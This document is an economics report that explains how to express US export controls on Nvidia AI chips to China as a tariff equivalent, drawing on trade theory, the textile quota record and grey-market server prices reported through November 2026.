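# Estimating the Tariff Equivalent of Export Controls on AI Chips

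## Export controls on AI chips and the idea of a tariff equivalent

A tariff equivalent is the percentage tax on a good that would have the same effect as some other restriction on trading it. Economists use it to compare quotas, bans, licensing rules and technical regulations on a single scale. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. The tariff equivalent of this requirement is the tax rate that would have had the same effect.

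### Tariffs, other barriers and the conversion between them

A tariff is a tax on goods that cross a border, usually imports. Most tariffs are ad valorem, meaning the importer pays a fixed percentage of the shipment's value, so a 10% tariff on a $1,000 machine costs $100.

Governments also restrict trade in many ways that involve no tax. *How Much Do Non-Tariff Measures Cost?* (Abbyad and Herman 2017), a survey by two staff economists at the US International Trade Commission, lists administrative procedures, technical and health regulations, customs formalities, financial rules, domestic subsidies and limits on quantity. The neutral term for all of these is "non-tariff measure". Writers tend to say "non-tariff barrier" when they think a government means to restrict trade, or restricts it more than its stated aim requires. Abbyad and Herman use the neutral term so that they can measure what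 a rule costs without judging its purpose. Export controls on chips fit this category a little awkwardly. When a food-safety rule makes imports more expensive, the extra cost is a side effect that regulators would rather avoid. The chip controls are meant to make advanced computing harder for Chinese firms to get, so a high tariff equivalent could be a sign that the policy works.

A toy example shows how the conversion goes. Suppose a machine sells for 100 abroad, and a country lets in only 1,000 of them a year although its buyers would want 2,000 at that price. The buyers bid against one another, and the price climbs until only 1,000 of them are still willing to pay, say at 130. A 30% tariff with no quota would have led to the same place. Importers could have brought in as many machines as they liked at 100, paid 30 in tax on each and charged 130, and at 130 they would have found 1,000 buyers.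 So the price-based tariff equivalent of the quota is 30%:

tariff equivalent = (price behind the restriction ÷ price elsewhere) − 1 = 130 ÷ 100 − 1 = 30%

The main reason to convert a quota into a tariff equivalent is that its size, here 1,000 machines, doesn't measure how tight it is. If buyers had wanted only 800, the same quota would have had no effect and its tariff equivalent would have been zero. The calculation assumes that the quota causes the whole price difference. If freight and an ordinary import duty would have brought the price to 110 anyway, the quota accounts only for the increase from 110 to 130, or about 18%.

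A tariff equivalent can be estimated from observed prices, as above, or from missing trade. In the second method, a researcher estimates how much a country would have imported without the restriction, compares that with what it did import, and calculates what tax would have produced the shortfall. This calculation needs a trade elasticity, the percentage by which the value of trade falls for each 1% rise in its cost. If imports are half of what the researcher expected, an elasticity of 5 implies a tax of about 15%, because 1.15 raised to the power of −5 is roughly one half. An elasticity of 2 implies a tax of about 41%. The price method needs two prices for the same good, which can be hard to find. The trade method can be used without them, but its result is very sensitive to the elasticity, which often comes from other research.

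Abbyad and Herman divide the methods slightly differently, into price gaps, value gaps and quantity gaps. Price gaps require the fewest assumptions, but their use is limited, which Abbyad and Herman attribute to a shortage of detailed, internationally comparable price data. Value gaps are more common because data on the value of trade are easier to get. Researchers usually estimate them with a gravity model, a statistical model that predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. Quantity gaps are rare, though the US International Trade Commission has used them in special cases where it had no price data.

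The missing-trade route can use the gap in either the value or the quantity of imports, and the two can differ. In the toy example, the quota halves the number of machines imported. If customs officers record each machine at 100, the value of imports also halves. If the foreign seller captures the higher price and customs officers record 130, the value falls by only 35%.

The studies in the survey give some sense of how large tariff equivalents normally are. Park (2002), working on trade in services, estimated figures for the United States from about 3% to 52%, depending on the sector. Fontagné and colleagues (2011) revised Park's method and got a range from 8.8% for government services to 98.4% for water transport. Both studies took their elasticity of 5.6 from earlier work. An OECD review, *Quantifying the Trade and Economic Effects of Non‑Tariff Measures*, offers a series of questions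 for choosing a method based on what the researcher or policymaker wants to know. That is sensible advice for AI chips, because how much trade was lost and how much more a Chinese buyer pays are quite different questions.

### Chips, servers and customs codes

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. The chips at issue are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the US company Nvidia and, to a lesser extent, its rival AMD. Nvidia's H100, H200 and deliberately weakened H20 belong to its Hopper generation, and its B300 belongs to the newer Blackwell generation.

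Data centres seldom buy these chips one at a time. A common unit of sale is a server with eight of them, joined by fast links so that the chips can work on one model together. The server also contains ordinary processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling. Sellers often quote a price for the whole server, so estimating the price per chip means subtracting an allowance for the other parts and dividing by eight.

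Customs officers record goods under Harmonized System (HS) codes. The first six digits are the same across countries, and each country may add more. A bare chip falls under heading 8542, electronic integrated circuits, which also covers the chips in cars and washing machines. A complete server falls under heading 8471, which also covers laptops. US export law uses a separate list that classifies chips by technical performance. An HS code therefore doesn't show whether a chip needs a licence, so a researcher with only trade statistics can't separate controlled goods from uncontrolled ones.

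### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

Legally, an export control of this kind is a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, maintains the list of controlled goods and decides on licence applications. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) explains that BIS considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The requirement is close to a ban if BIS presumes that it will refuse applications, and more like rationing if it judges each case separately. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make with US technology. This matters because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and many of them need never pass through the United States.

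The first comprehensive controls, dated 7 October 2022, barred the sale of high-end AI chips to any entity operating in China. Nvidia kept selling Chinese customers slightly slower chips that stayed under the limits. BIS concluded that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it extended the controls to a much larger set of chips. Allen and Goldston note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of the slower chips, the H800, which Nvidia could sell freely until that revision. For about a year, then, the controls banned particular chips but did much less to restrict purchases of computing power. A tariff equivalent for the banned chips would have been much higher than one for the computing power they provide. The licence requirement from these two rules is still in place in December 2026.

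In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026.

Nvidia had designed the H20 to meet the tightened limits. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the US government blocked the chip in April 2025 but told Nvidia three months later that sales could resume. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% payment to the US government. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026, when it replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra.

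That opening still formally exists, but Nvidia has stopped using it. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Her statement covers the H200 and any licensed H20s, since both are Hopper chips. The Chinese government has also restricted H200 imports.

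The newest rule covers rented chips, which a Chinese company can use without importing them by paying a data centre in another country for access over the internet. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop firms from using such rentals to get around the existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026 and it took effect on 19 November. As of early December, the rule is in force but not quite settled. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until mid-February, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence.

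The controls may change again. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten them if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

A tariff equivalent for the controls means little without a date and a product, because licensing policy and sales have both changed over time. In November 2025, BIS would have presumed that a licence for an H200 should be denied. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. A month later it was shipping none, although US licensing policy for the H200 had not changed.

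### What a credible number would be for

One use of a tariff equivalent is to compare a ban with a tariff. Under the H200 arrangement, the United States already levies a 25% ad valorem tariff on eligible chips that pass through the country on their way to China. A legislator who wants to know whether that tariff is a heavier burden than the ban on the B300 needs the ban expressed as a percentage too. Trade negotiators have long wanted such figures to see what they would gain or give up by relaxing a rule.

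Tariff equivalents are also useful in economic models. Simulations of trade policy take tariff rates as inputs, and Abbyad and Herman point out that a modeller who wants to simulate the removal of a non-tariff measure has to supply a tariff rate in its place. Someone modelling how the chip controls affect Chinese investment in AI, or Nvidia's sales, therefore has to choose a rate, and a model that starts from 5% would give very different results from one that starts from 400%.

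A regularly updated estimate could also help track enforcement. The price of a restricted chip in China should rise relative to its price elsewhere if smuggling becomes harder, and fall if the controls leak. But the price elsewhere moves too. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that in the days after the November rule sellers were offering thousands of B300s, some of which had been meant for data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia were looking for American tenants, and rental prices had dipped. Tighter controls can therefore widen the gap partly by lowering chip prices outside China, which an analyst who watched only Chinese prices would miss.

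*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported resale quotes of five to six times the US price. This implies a tariff equivalent of at least 400%, more than four times the 98.4% that Fontagné and colleagues found for water transport. But the quotes are for one banned product, and the controls may raise the cost of computing in China by much less.

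## What it means for a tariff to be equivalent to an export control

A tariff can be equivalent to an export control because it leads to the same price for the buyer, the same quantity of trade, or the same loss of welfare, measured in money. A resale price of five times the US price implies a tariff equivalent of 400% only in the first sense. In the simplest textbook market, one tariff rate matches all three effects. The market for AI chips is far from that simple, so an estimate of the tariff equivalent means little unless the reader knows which effect the tariff is meant to match.

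### Same quantity, same price, same loss

In a hypothetical market, Chinese buyers want 80,000 chips a year at $20,000 each, and every $1,000 increase in price reduces sales by 1,000. Each chip costs $20,000 to supply, and competition among sellers keeps the price at that level. If the US government limits sales to 40,000 a year, the price rises to $60,000. A 200% tariff would produce the same price and quantity.

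It is harder to find a tariff that causes the same loss as the export control. Buyers pay an extra $40,000 on each of 40,000 chips, or $1.6 billion in total. They also go without another 40,000 chips that were worth more to them than $20,000 each, which brings their total loss to $2.4 billion. A 200% US export tax would cause China the same loss, because the US government would collect the revenue. But if the Chinese government charged a 200% import tariff, the $1.6 billion would stay in China, and the country's net loss would be only $0.8 billion. The import tariff would have to be about 346% to cause a net loss of $2.4 billion.

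So the same limit on sales causes China the same loss as a 200% export tax or a 346% import tariff. The export-tax equivalent is the more natural measure for a restriction imposed by the exporting country, since neither an export tax nor an export control gives revenue to the buyers' government. Hansen and Sala (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas for Customs Unions*, make a related point about partial trade reforms: a quota can have the same economic effects as a tariff but different implications for welfare.

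### Bhagwati's result and its conditions

In 1965 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati worked out when a tariff and a quota are equivalent. A quota creates a gap between the price at home and the price abroad, which economists call the implicit tariff. If the government replaces the quota with an actual tariff at that rate, imports should stay the same. If it instead replaces a tariff with a quota that allows the same level of imports, the implicit tariff should equal the old tariff rate. Both conditions hold in the invented chip market.

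The equivalence between a tariff and a quota depends on everyone in the market competing. *Rent Sharing in the Multifibre Arrangement* (Krishna, Erzan and Tan, 1991) goes through the cases in which Bhagwati dropped that assumption. In one, the importing country has only one producer of its own. If that producer raises its price, its customers can switch to imports under a tariff, but not under a quota that other buyers have already used up. In a worked example from *Tariffs vs Quotas with Domestic Monopoly*, a 50% tariff lets in 10 units and leads to a price of 75, while a quota of 10 units leads to a price of 97, which is 94% above the world price of 50. A dominant Chinese chipmaker would benefit in the same way if US controls kept its foreign rivals out.

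Equivalence also requires the holders of import licences to compete with each other. A firm that owned all the licences could leave some unused to make the rest more valuable, making the effective quota tighter than the official one. Bhagwati's 1965 paper did not deal with market power among foreign sellers, which is the problem in Nvidia's case.

Even under full competition, the equivalence can fail if demand changes. Kreinin (1970), in *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas*, objected that the standard result holds only in a static market. Suppose AI becomes more useful and Chinese buyers in the invented market will now pay $40,000 more per chip at any given quantity. If the limit is still 40,000 chips, the price rises to $100,000 and the tariff equivalent doubles to 400%. Under a 200% tax, the price would have stayed at $60,000 and sales would have doubled to 80,000. A tariff equivalent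 for chip controls can therefore go out of date without any change in the rules. Later research has added more exceptions, and *Monopoly Power in Domestic Production, Smuggling, and the Non-Equivalence Between Tariffs* lists uncertainty, retaliation by trading partners and competition among firms to obtain the licences.

### A seller with market power

The invented market now has a single seller that sets its own price, with the same buyers and $20,000 cost as at the start. Without any controls, the seller makes the most profit by charging $60,000 and selling 40,000 chips. The US government then limits it to 20,000 chips. It raises its price to $80,000, because it can still sell 20,000 chips at that price. How large is the tariff equivalent?

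- If the analyst compares what buyers pay with what the seller charges, it is zero, because both figures are $80,000.
- If the comparison is with the $60,000 that buyers paid before, it is 33%.
- If the question is what percentage tax would have cut sales to 20,000, it is 200%.

The last figure is so high because the seller absorbs much of the tax. Under a 200% tax, it would cut its price to about $26,700, the tax would add about $53,300, and buyers would pay the same $80,000. The equivalent rate also depends on the form of the tax. A flat charge of $40,000 per chip would also reduce sales to 20,000, but the seller would keep $40,000 per chip, so the tax would be only 100% of its price. Under a percentage tax, each cut in the seller's price also reduces the tax, which encourages the seller to cut further.

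Bhagwati's *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1968) shows that with a foreign monopolist, the implicit tariff under the quota is zero, but only a positive tariff would produce the same imports. With a monopoly among importers, the implicit tariff is higher than the tariff that would produce the same imports.

Unlike the seller in this example, Nvidia has competitors, and a customer in another country may resell its chips, which limits how much more it can charge in China than elsewhere. Krishna (1989), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, studied a monopolist who has to charge one world price because resale is free. Even then, a licence to import under a quota can be worth nothing, because the monopolist responds to a mild quota by raising its price everywhere.

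Krishna's example shows how tight the quota has to be before a licence has any value. The home and foreign markets have N and n identical buyers, and each buyer's demand has a constant elasticity ε, so a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by about ε%. The licence is worthless until the quota falls below this fraction of free-trade imports:

critical fraction = [(ε − 1 − N/n) ÷ (ε − 1)]^ε

With two markets of equal size and an elasticity of 3, this fraction is one-eighth, so the government could cut imports by 87% and a licence would still sell for nothing. If the home market has only a fifth of the world's buyers, the fraction is about two-thirds. A severe restriction on a country with a modest share of Nvidia's sales would therefore create a gap between the Chinese price and Nvidia's price. A mild restriction might not, so finding no gap for a lightly restricted chip wouldn't show that the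 restriction had no effect.

### Why a complete ban has no single equivalent

In the original competitive market, a 400% tax raises the price to $100,000 and ends all sales, as would any higher tax. An analyst who knows only that a ban has reduced sales to zero can therefore find at most a lower bound on the equivalent tax. Even that requires knowing the highest price any buyer would pay, which sales records from before the ban don't show.

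The tariff equivalent is easier to estimate when some chips are smuggled. Suppose that smugglers deliver 10,000 chips despite the ban, and buyers bid the price up to $90,000. A 350% tax would also have left sales of 10,000, so the ban has a finite tariff equivalent, which an analyst can find if the smugglers' prices are observable. Those prices also set a lower limit on the equivalent of a complete ban. If some buyers will pay $90,000 for a smuggled chip, a tax below 350% could not have ended the trade.

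The straight-line demand in this example has a top price. Many trade models instead assume a constant elasticity, which means that some demand survives at any price, however high. The tax that matches a given fall in imports is then

tax = (imports without the ban ÷ imports with the ban)^(1/elasticity) − 1

The equivalent tax grows without limit as imports under the ban approach zero. With an elasticity of 2, a 99% fall in imports implies a tax of 900%, and a 99.99% fall implies 9,900%. With an elasticity of 5, the figures are about 151% and 531%. The estimate for an almost complete ban therefore depends heavily on the few chips still recorded as imports, which could be real or clerical errors.

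The harm levels off as the tax rises. With an elasticity of 2, buyers who lose all access to a product suffer a loss equal to what they used to spend on it. A 900% tax already causes 90% of that loss, and a 9,900% tax causes 99%. A tariff equivalent that is eleven times as high can therefore mean only 10% more harm.

### Who collects the money

Whatever the restriction, someone receives the difference between the price buyers pay and the cost of supplying the good. The treasury receives it under a tax, and whoever holds the right to sell receives it under a quota. Economists call this profit the quota rent. A government can give the licences away, or auction them and keep the rent. If firms have to compete for licences by lobbying, they may use up much of the rent. A government can also ask the exporting country to limit its own sales, in which case the exporters usually keep the rent. Macmillan's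 textbook chapter *Import Quotas* reports that in the mid-1980s, import quotas caused efficiency losses of $8 billion to $12 billion a year in the United States, and a further $7 billion to $17 billion a year in rent went to foreigners.

With a leaky ban, the markup goes to resellers, but not all of it is rent. Part of it covers the smuggler's costs of finding chips, setting up companies to buy them, moving them through other countries and risking their loss. The split between rent and costs doesn't matter for measuring how much more buyers pay for a chip, but it matters a great deal for comparing the ban with a tax, because tax revenue is a transfer from one party to another, while the smuggler's costs waste real resources.

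The profit can also disappear from the price of a licence without disappearing from the market. A monopolist like the one in Krishna's model takes it by charging more for the goods. A powerful buyer can take it too. Krishna and her two co-authors describe a single importer who bargains with a single licence holder, and they reach this result:

licence price = β × (price in the restricted market − supply price)

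Here β is the licence holder's bargaining strength, from 0 to 1. If β is 0.5, a licence price of $1,000 means the real gap is $2,000. Large Chinese technology companies might have this sort of power over resellers, in which case a reseller's profit would understate how much the controls raise prices for the final users of the computing.

### The textile quotas, which had a visible price

For some decades, it was possible to measure the tariff equivalent of textile quotas almost directly. The Multi-Fibre Arrangement (MFA), an international agreement dating from 1974, let rich countries limit imports of clothing and textiles by product and exporting country. The United States set the limits for Hong Kong, then its largest foreign supplier, but the Hong Kong government decided which local firms could export under them.

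Hong Kong allocated quotas mainly on past exports and let firms transfer them. A firm that took over another's quota for a single year could ship under it that year, while the original holder kept its claim to future quota. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Hong Kong's Textiles Quota Allocation System*, firms had to register these transfers, but the government let the market set the price. The market could work because the rules discouraged hoarding. A firm that used at least 95% of its quota kept the full amount for the following year, and a firm that used less got only what it had used.

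The price of a one-year transfer should equal the difference between what US importers paid for a garment and what it cost to supply. If the right to export a sweater brings in $3 of extra profit, firms without quota will bid up to $3 for it, and no holder will accept much less. Morkre (1984), in *Import Quotas on Textiles*, a study for the US Federal Trade Commission, used this reasoning to estimate the quotas' effect from 1980 licence prices. The table shows four of the nine product groups for which he had data. He gave the licence price as a share of an import price that included the licence. Dividing the licence price by the import price without the licence gives the tariff equivalent.

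| Product, 1980 | Import price | Licence price | Licence as share of import price | Tariff equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cotton blouses | $3.44 | $0.06 | 1.7% | 2% |
| Cotton sweaters | $6.11 | $1.67 | 27.3% | 38% |
| Cotton trousers | $5.26 | $1.73 | 32.9% | 49% |
| Wool sweaters | $7.22 | $3.34 | 46.3% | 86% |

For all nine groups together, Morkre estimated the rent at $218 million on imports of $953 million, a tariff equivalent of about 30%. Under one agreement and in a single year, the quotas had equivalents ranging from 2% to 86% depending on the garment. Equivalents also changed quickly. Krishna and colleagues report that the economist Carl Hamilton used licence prices to calculate an import tariff equivalent of 9% for 1981 and 37% for 1982.

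Krishna, Erzan and Tan doubted that licence prices captured the whole gap. Morkre had assumed that Hong Kong firms kept all the rent because so many US importers competed for their goods. They tested this assumption with data on ten groups of clothing from 1981 to 1988. If it were right, and Hong Kong and US clothes were interchangeable, the Hong Kong price, including the licence, duty and freight, should have risen by $1 whenever the US price was $1 higher. It rose by only $0.53, which suggests that US importers kept a good part of the rent, though the two countries may simply have produced different clothes. A check for differences in the product mix found none, but it had only eight observations for each group and could easily have missed them. If importers did keep part of the rent, the licence prices gave too low a tariff equivalent.

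The expiry of the last quotas on 1 January 2005 allowed another check. Harrigan and Barrows (2006), in *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy*, found that US import prices for previously restricted Chinese clothing and textiles fell by 38% that year, while prices of unrestricted Chinese goods hardly changed. The quotas had therefore held prices about 61% above the level that followed. This method doesn't require a licence price, but it does require the government to remove the restriction suddenly and change little else.

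Chip controls have no counterpart to the Hong Kong market. BIS hasn't published a total number of chips it will allow, and because it vets each buyer, an exporter can't simply sell its permission to the highest bidder. No office registers transfers of smuggled chips. The closest substitute for a licence price is a reseller's markup, which mixes rent with the costs and risks of smuggling.

The textile quotas also show why a single percentage can mislead for a whole category of goods. They limited the number of items, so a licence cost the same for a cheap garment as for an expensive one in the same category. A $5 licence adds 50% to the price of a $10 sweater but only 10% to the price of a $50 one. Importers therefore shifted towards more expensive clothes, and Harrigan and Barrows found that the mix moved back towards cheaper ones when the quotas ended. Smuggling could have a similar effect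 on chips. If hiding a server costs about the same whatever chips it contains, smugglers will prefer the most valuable chips, and the percentage markup on these may be lower than on weaker models.

### A simulated ban and a 400% export tariff

*Modeling Semiconductor Export Restrictions and the US-China Trade Conflict* (Funke and Wende, 2023) uses a model of the world economy to compare a ban on semiconductors with an export tariff. The model divides the world into the United States, China and the rest of the world. Each region has five industries, which make cutting-edge chips, lower-grade chips, intermediate goods, low-tech final goods and high-tech final goods. The model simulates the economy quarter by quarter after a policy change, as firms enter or leave each industry.

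In this model, each semiconductor firm makes its own variety of chip, and lower-grade varieties are easier to substitute for one another than cutting-edge ones. A ban removes a percentage of the varieties from the Chinese market. This is closer to the actual controls than a uniform limit on quantity would be, since BIS restricts only the more powerful chips.

Funke and Wende simulated four cases. When the United States alone bans exports of half of its semiconductor varieties, Chinese GDP falls by just over 0.3%, and when it bans 80%, by just over 0.6%. In the third case, the rest of the world joins in, the ban covers 80% of cutting-edge varieties, and Chinese GDP falls by almost 1.1% in the year after the ban begins. In the fourth, the rest of the world replaces its ban with a 400% export tariff on its semiconductors, while the United States keeps an 80% ban because its Constitution prohibits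 taxes on exports. China's GDP loss is about the same as in the third case.

Funke and Wende chose a 400% tariff to represent an 80% ban before running the simulation, so it is not an estimate. They reasoned that a buyer with a fixed budget who faces five times the price can buy only a fifth as much, a fall of 80%. This implicitly assumes a trade elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 2, a tax of about 124% would reduce imports by 80%, and with an elasticity of 5, a tax of about 38% would be enough. The B300 resale quotes imply a figure similar to 400% only by coincidence.

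The simulation does show how the policies differ even when the fall in GDP is the same. Under the ban, Chinese buyers lose some varieties completely, which hurts more when those varieties are harder to replace. Under the tariff, every variety is still available, but China is poorer because the revenue goes to the governments that charge the tariff. In the model, these two losses happen to be about equal. If cutting-edge chips were harder to replace, the ban would have hurt China more, and the tariff rate that matched it would have been different.

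A ban also cuts off some exporters entirely and sharply raises the average revenue of those that can still sell to China, while a tariff reduces revenue for all exporters. In the simulations of the bans, the US semiconductor industry loses revenue, Chinese makers of lower-grade chips gain revenue, and US high-tech manufacturers benefit because semiconductors become cheaper for them. The model covers all semiconductors, not just AI chips, so its GDP figures can't be applied to the controls on Nvidia's products.

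### The denial wedge

None of these equivalents is quite what someone needs who wants to know how much more expensive the controls make AI computing in China. The denial wedge is a measure of this. It is the percentage by which the controls raise a Chinese buyer's cost of a unit of effective compute, which is computing capacity adjusted for how much useful AI work it does:

denial wedge = (cost per unit with the controls ÷ cost per unit without them) − 1

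Both costs refer to the same buyer, date and kind of work. They include the hardware price and any extra spending on electricity, repairs or engineers that a substitute chip requires. The numerator is an average over all the channels the buyer uses, including legal purchases, resellers, domestic chips and rented computing. The marginal denial wedge is the same ratio for the last unit bought.

A simple case shows how far apart the possible answers are. A Chinese company wants 100 chips of one model at list price. It gets 70 at list price and 20 from a reseller at five times list price, and nobody will sell it the other 10. We assume for now that the list price would have been the same without the controls.

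| What the analyst measures | Calculation, with list price = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Only the chips bought at list price | 1 − 1 | 0% |
| The average for the 90 chips bought | (70 × 1 + 20 × 5) ÷ 90 − 1 | 89% |
| The last chip bought | 5 − 1 | 400% |
| All 100 chips, valuing the missing 10 at five times list | (70 + 100 + 50) ÷ 100 − 1 | 120% |
| The fall in purchases, using an elasticity of 5 | (100 ÷ 90)^(1/5) − 1 | 2% |

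The average denial wedge is 89%, and the marginal one is 400%. A company needs the average to work out how much computing it got for last year's budget. To decide whether to expand, it needs the price of the next chip, which is at least five times the list price.

The average wedge leaves out the chips that the company couldn't get. Suppose the reseller goes out of business and the company is left with its 70 chips at list price. Its average wedge falls from 89% to zero, even though the company is worse off. An average wedge is therefore incomplete without the quantity that buyers wanted but couldn't obtain.

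Pricing the missing chips requires estimating their shadow price, which is what one more chip would be worth to the company. If the company would have bought more at five times list price but found none for sale, the shadow price is at least five times list, and the figure for the whole order is at least 120%. If it stopped buying because the reseller's price was too high, the missing chips were worth between one and five times list to the company, and the figure for the whole order is between 80% and 120%.

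The missing-trade estimate of 2% in the last row is far too low for this company. A buyer with an elasticity of 5 would have given up almost all of its purchases at five times the list price, but this company still bought 20 chips. The missing-trade method can produce a very low estimate even when buyers are paying a great deal to get around a restriction.

So far, the company has wanted only one model of chip. Suppose that a Chinese chip can do the same work at twice the list-price cost per unit of effective compute, and that the company's software runs on it without trouble. The company then has no reason to pay the reseller. It buys 70 units of computing at list price and 30 at twice list price, so its average denial wedge is 30%. The reseller may still be asking five times list price for the banned chip, but that 400% wedge applies only to that chip model, not to computing in general.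 If some of the company's work runs only on Nvidia chips, the company may keep paying the reseller for chips to do that work.

The calculation still assumes that the controls didn't change the list price, but they may have. Most price comparisons use the current US price as the reference, so they measure a price gap, not a denial wedge. In Funke and Wende's simulations, the controls make chips cheaper for US buyers because sellers lose some of their Chinese customers. In Krishna's model, a monopolist instead raises its price everywhere in response to a moderate quota, although the increase shrinks as the quota gets very tight. The company that bought 90 chips had an average denial wedge of 89% if the controls didn't change the list price, 72% if the list price would have been 10% higher without them, and 110% if it would have been 10% lower.

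## Price gaps between China and the United States

Applied to AI chips, the price method compares what a chip costs in China with what the same chip costs in the United States on the same date:

price gap = (price in China ÷ price in the United States) − 1

Almost all reported Chinese prices for banned chips come from journalists who asked resellers. By their figures, the price gap for a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips grew from about 17% in late 2025 to at least 400% in November 2026. Neither figure can be used as a denial wedge without adjustment, because part of the gap would exist without the controls, and prices don't capture the full burden of the controls on buyers.

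### What to take out and what to add

An analyst can get closer to the wedge by adjusting the Chinese price first:

adjusted gap = (Chinese price before tax − ordinary trading costs + extra costs to the buyer) ÷ US price − 1

Value-added tax is the largest item to take out. China charges 13% on ordinary goods that come in from Hong Kong, according to *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), an October 2026 report by the Chinese business magazine Caijing. A company would pay the same tax on a legally imported chip, so the tax raises its costs by the same proportion with and without the controls and cancels out of the wedge. To remove it, the analyst divides a tax-inclusive price by 1.13, which turns a gap of 50% into 33% and a gap of 15% into 2%. Published quotes rarely mention tax, and buyers and sellers may have to negotiate who pays it. In one deal for AMD servers that Caijing followed, the seller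 would cover only 10 of the 13 percentage points.

Ordinary trading costs are the freight, insurance, import duty and dealer's margin that a legal sale would involve. They are probably small, because China charges no standard duty on most chips and computers under the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement, and freight is minor for a machine that costs half a million dollars. Only these ordinary costs should be subtracted from the price gap. If the controls force a server onto a longer route, the extra freight belongs in the wedge. So does whatever a reseller earns beyond a normal dealer's margin, because that is mostly a premium for scarcity or risk, both of which the controls cause.

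Buyers bear some costs of the controls after the sale. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems (Pan, Mo and Chen, 30 April 2026). Suppose an owner loses 5% of a server's capacity each year for lack of repairs. Over three years, the owner gets about 95% of the computing a supported server would have delivered, so each unit of computing costs about 5% more than on a supported server bought at the same price.

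The quoted price includes some of the reseller's legal risk, since a reseller who might go to prison charges more, but it excludes the buyer's own risk. Pan and colleagues say that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear US sanctions. The quoted price also excludes losses to fraud. If one payment in ten buys nothing, each server that arrives costs 11% more than its quoted price.

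Some of these adjustments raise the estimated gap and others lower it. Suppose that missing support and the buyer's risks together cost 15% of the price before tax, and that ordinary trading costs are $30,000. For a quote of $3 million including tax and a US price of $550,000, the gap is 445% before adjustment and 450% after. The 15% is invented, and nobody has published data good enough to replace it. The choice of figure hardly matters for a gap of 400%, but it could determine whether a gap of 17% remains after adjustment.

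### Reported prices from 2024 to November 2026

The earliest comparison is of rental prices. In 2024 the Financial Times found that Chinese data centres charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020. The same server cost about $10 an hour in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. According to Lee and Li's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, the Financial Times had found by July 2025 that Chinese vendors sold servers with eight B200s, an earlier Blackwell chip than the B300, for RMB 3 million to 3.5 million, a markup of 50%.

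In April 2026, four industry sources told Pan and colleagues that a B300 server cost about RMB 7 million in China, up from about RMB 4 million in late 2025. Two of them put the US price at about $550,000, up from about $500,000. In June, several Chinese chip traders were interviewed by the Financial Times, which reported a price above RMB 8 million for the DGX B300, Nvidia's flagship server, compared with about $400,000 in the United States. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* summarises that report. Caijing's sources gave prices for April, September and October. On 25 November, the Washington Post reported that sellers had quoted it prices of $3 million to $3.4 million, compared with $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. Ferreira's headline the next day also gave a top price of $3.4 million.

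The table shows price gaps before any correction. It uses Reuters's April exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar for both April and late 2025. For September and October, it uses a rate of 6.71, derived from a conversion in the Caijing report.

| Date | Product | Price in China | US price | Price gap | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2024 | Eight A100s, hourly rent | $6 | about $10 | −40% | Financial Times, via GZERO Media |
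| July 2025 | B200 server | RMB 3–3.5m ($420,000–490,000) | $280,000–327,000, implied by the markup | 50% | Financial Times, via Lee and Li |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | about RMB 4m ($586,000) | about $500,000 | 17% | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | B300 server | RMB 5.5–7m ($0.81–1.02m) | about $550,000 | 46–86% | Pan and colleagues; Caijing |
| June 2026 | DGX B300 server | over RMB 8m ($1.1m) | about $400,000 | 175% | Financial Times, via OODA Loop |
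| September 2026 | B300 server | over RMB 15m ($2.2m) | about $550,000 | over 300% | Caijing |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 server | over RMB 17m ($2.5m) | about $550,000 | over 360% | Caijing |
| 25 November 2026 | B300 server | $3–3.4m | $500,000–600,000 | 400–580% | Washington Post |

The November range is wide mainly because the US price is uncertain. The sellers' quote of $3 million is 400% above a US price of $600,000 and 500% above one of $500,000. If the quote included value-added tax, the price before tax was about $2.65 million and the gap was between 342% and 431%.

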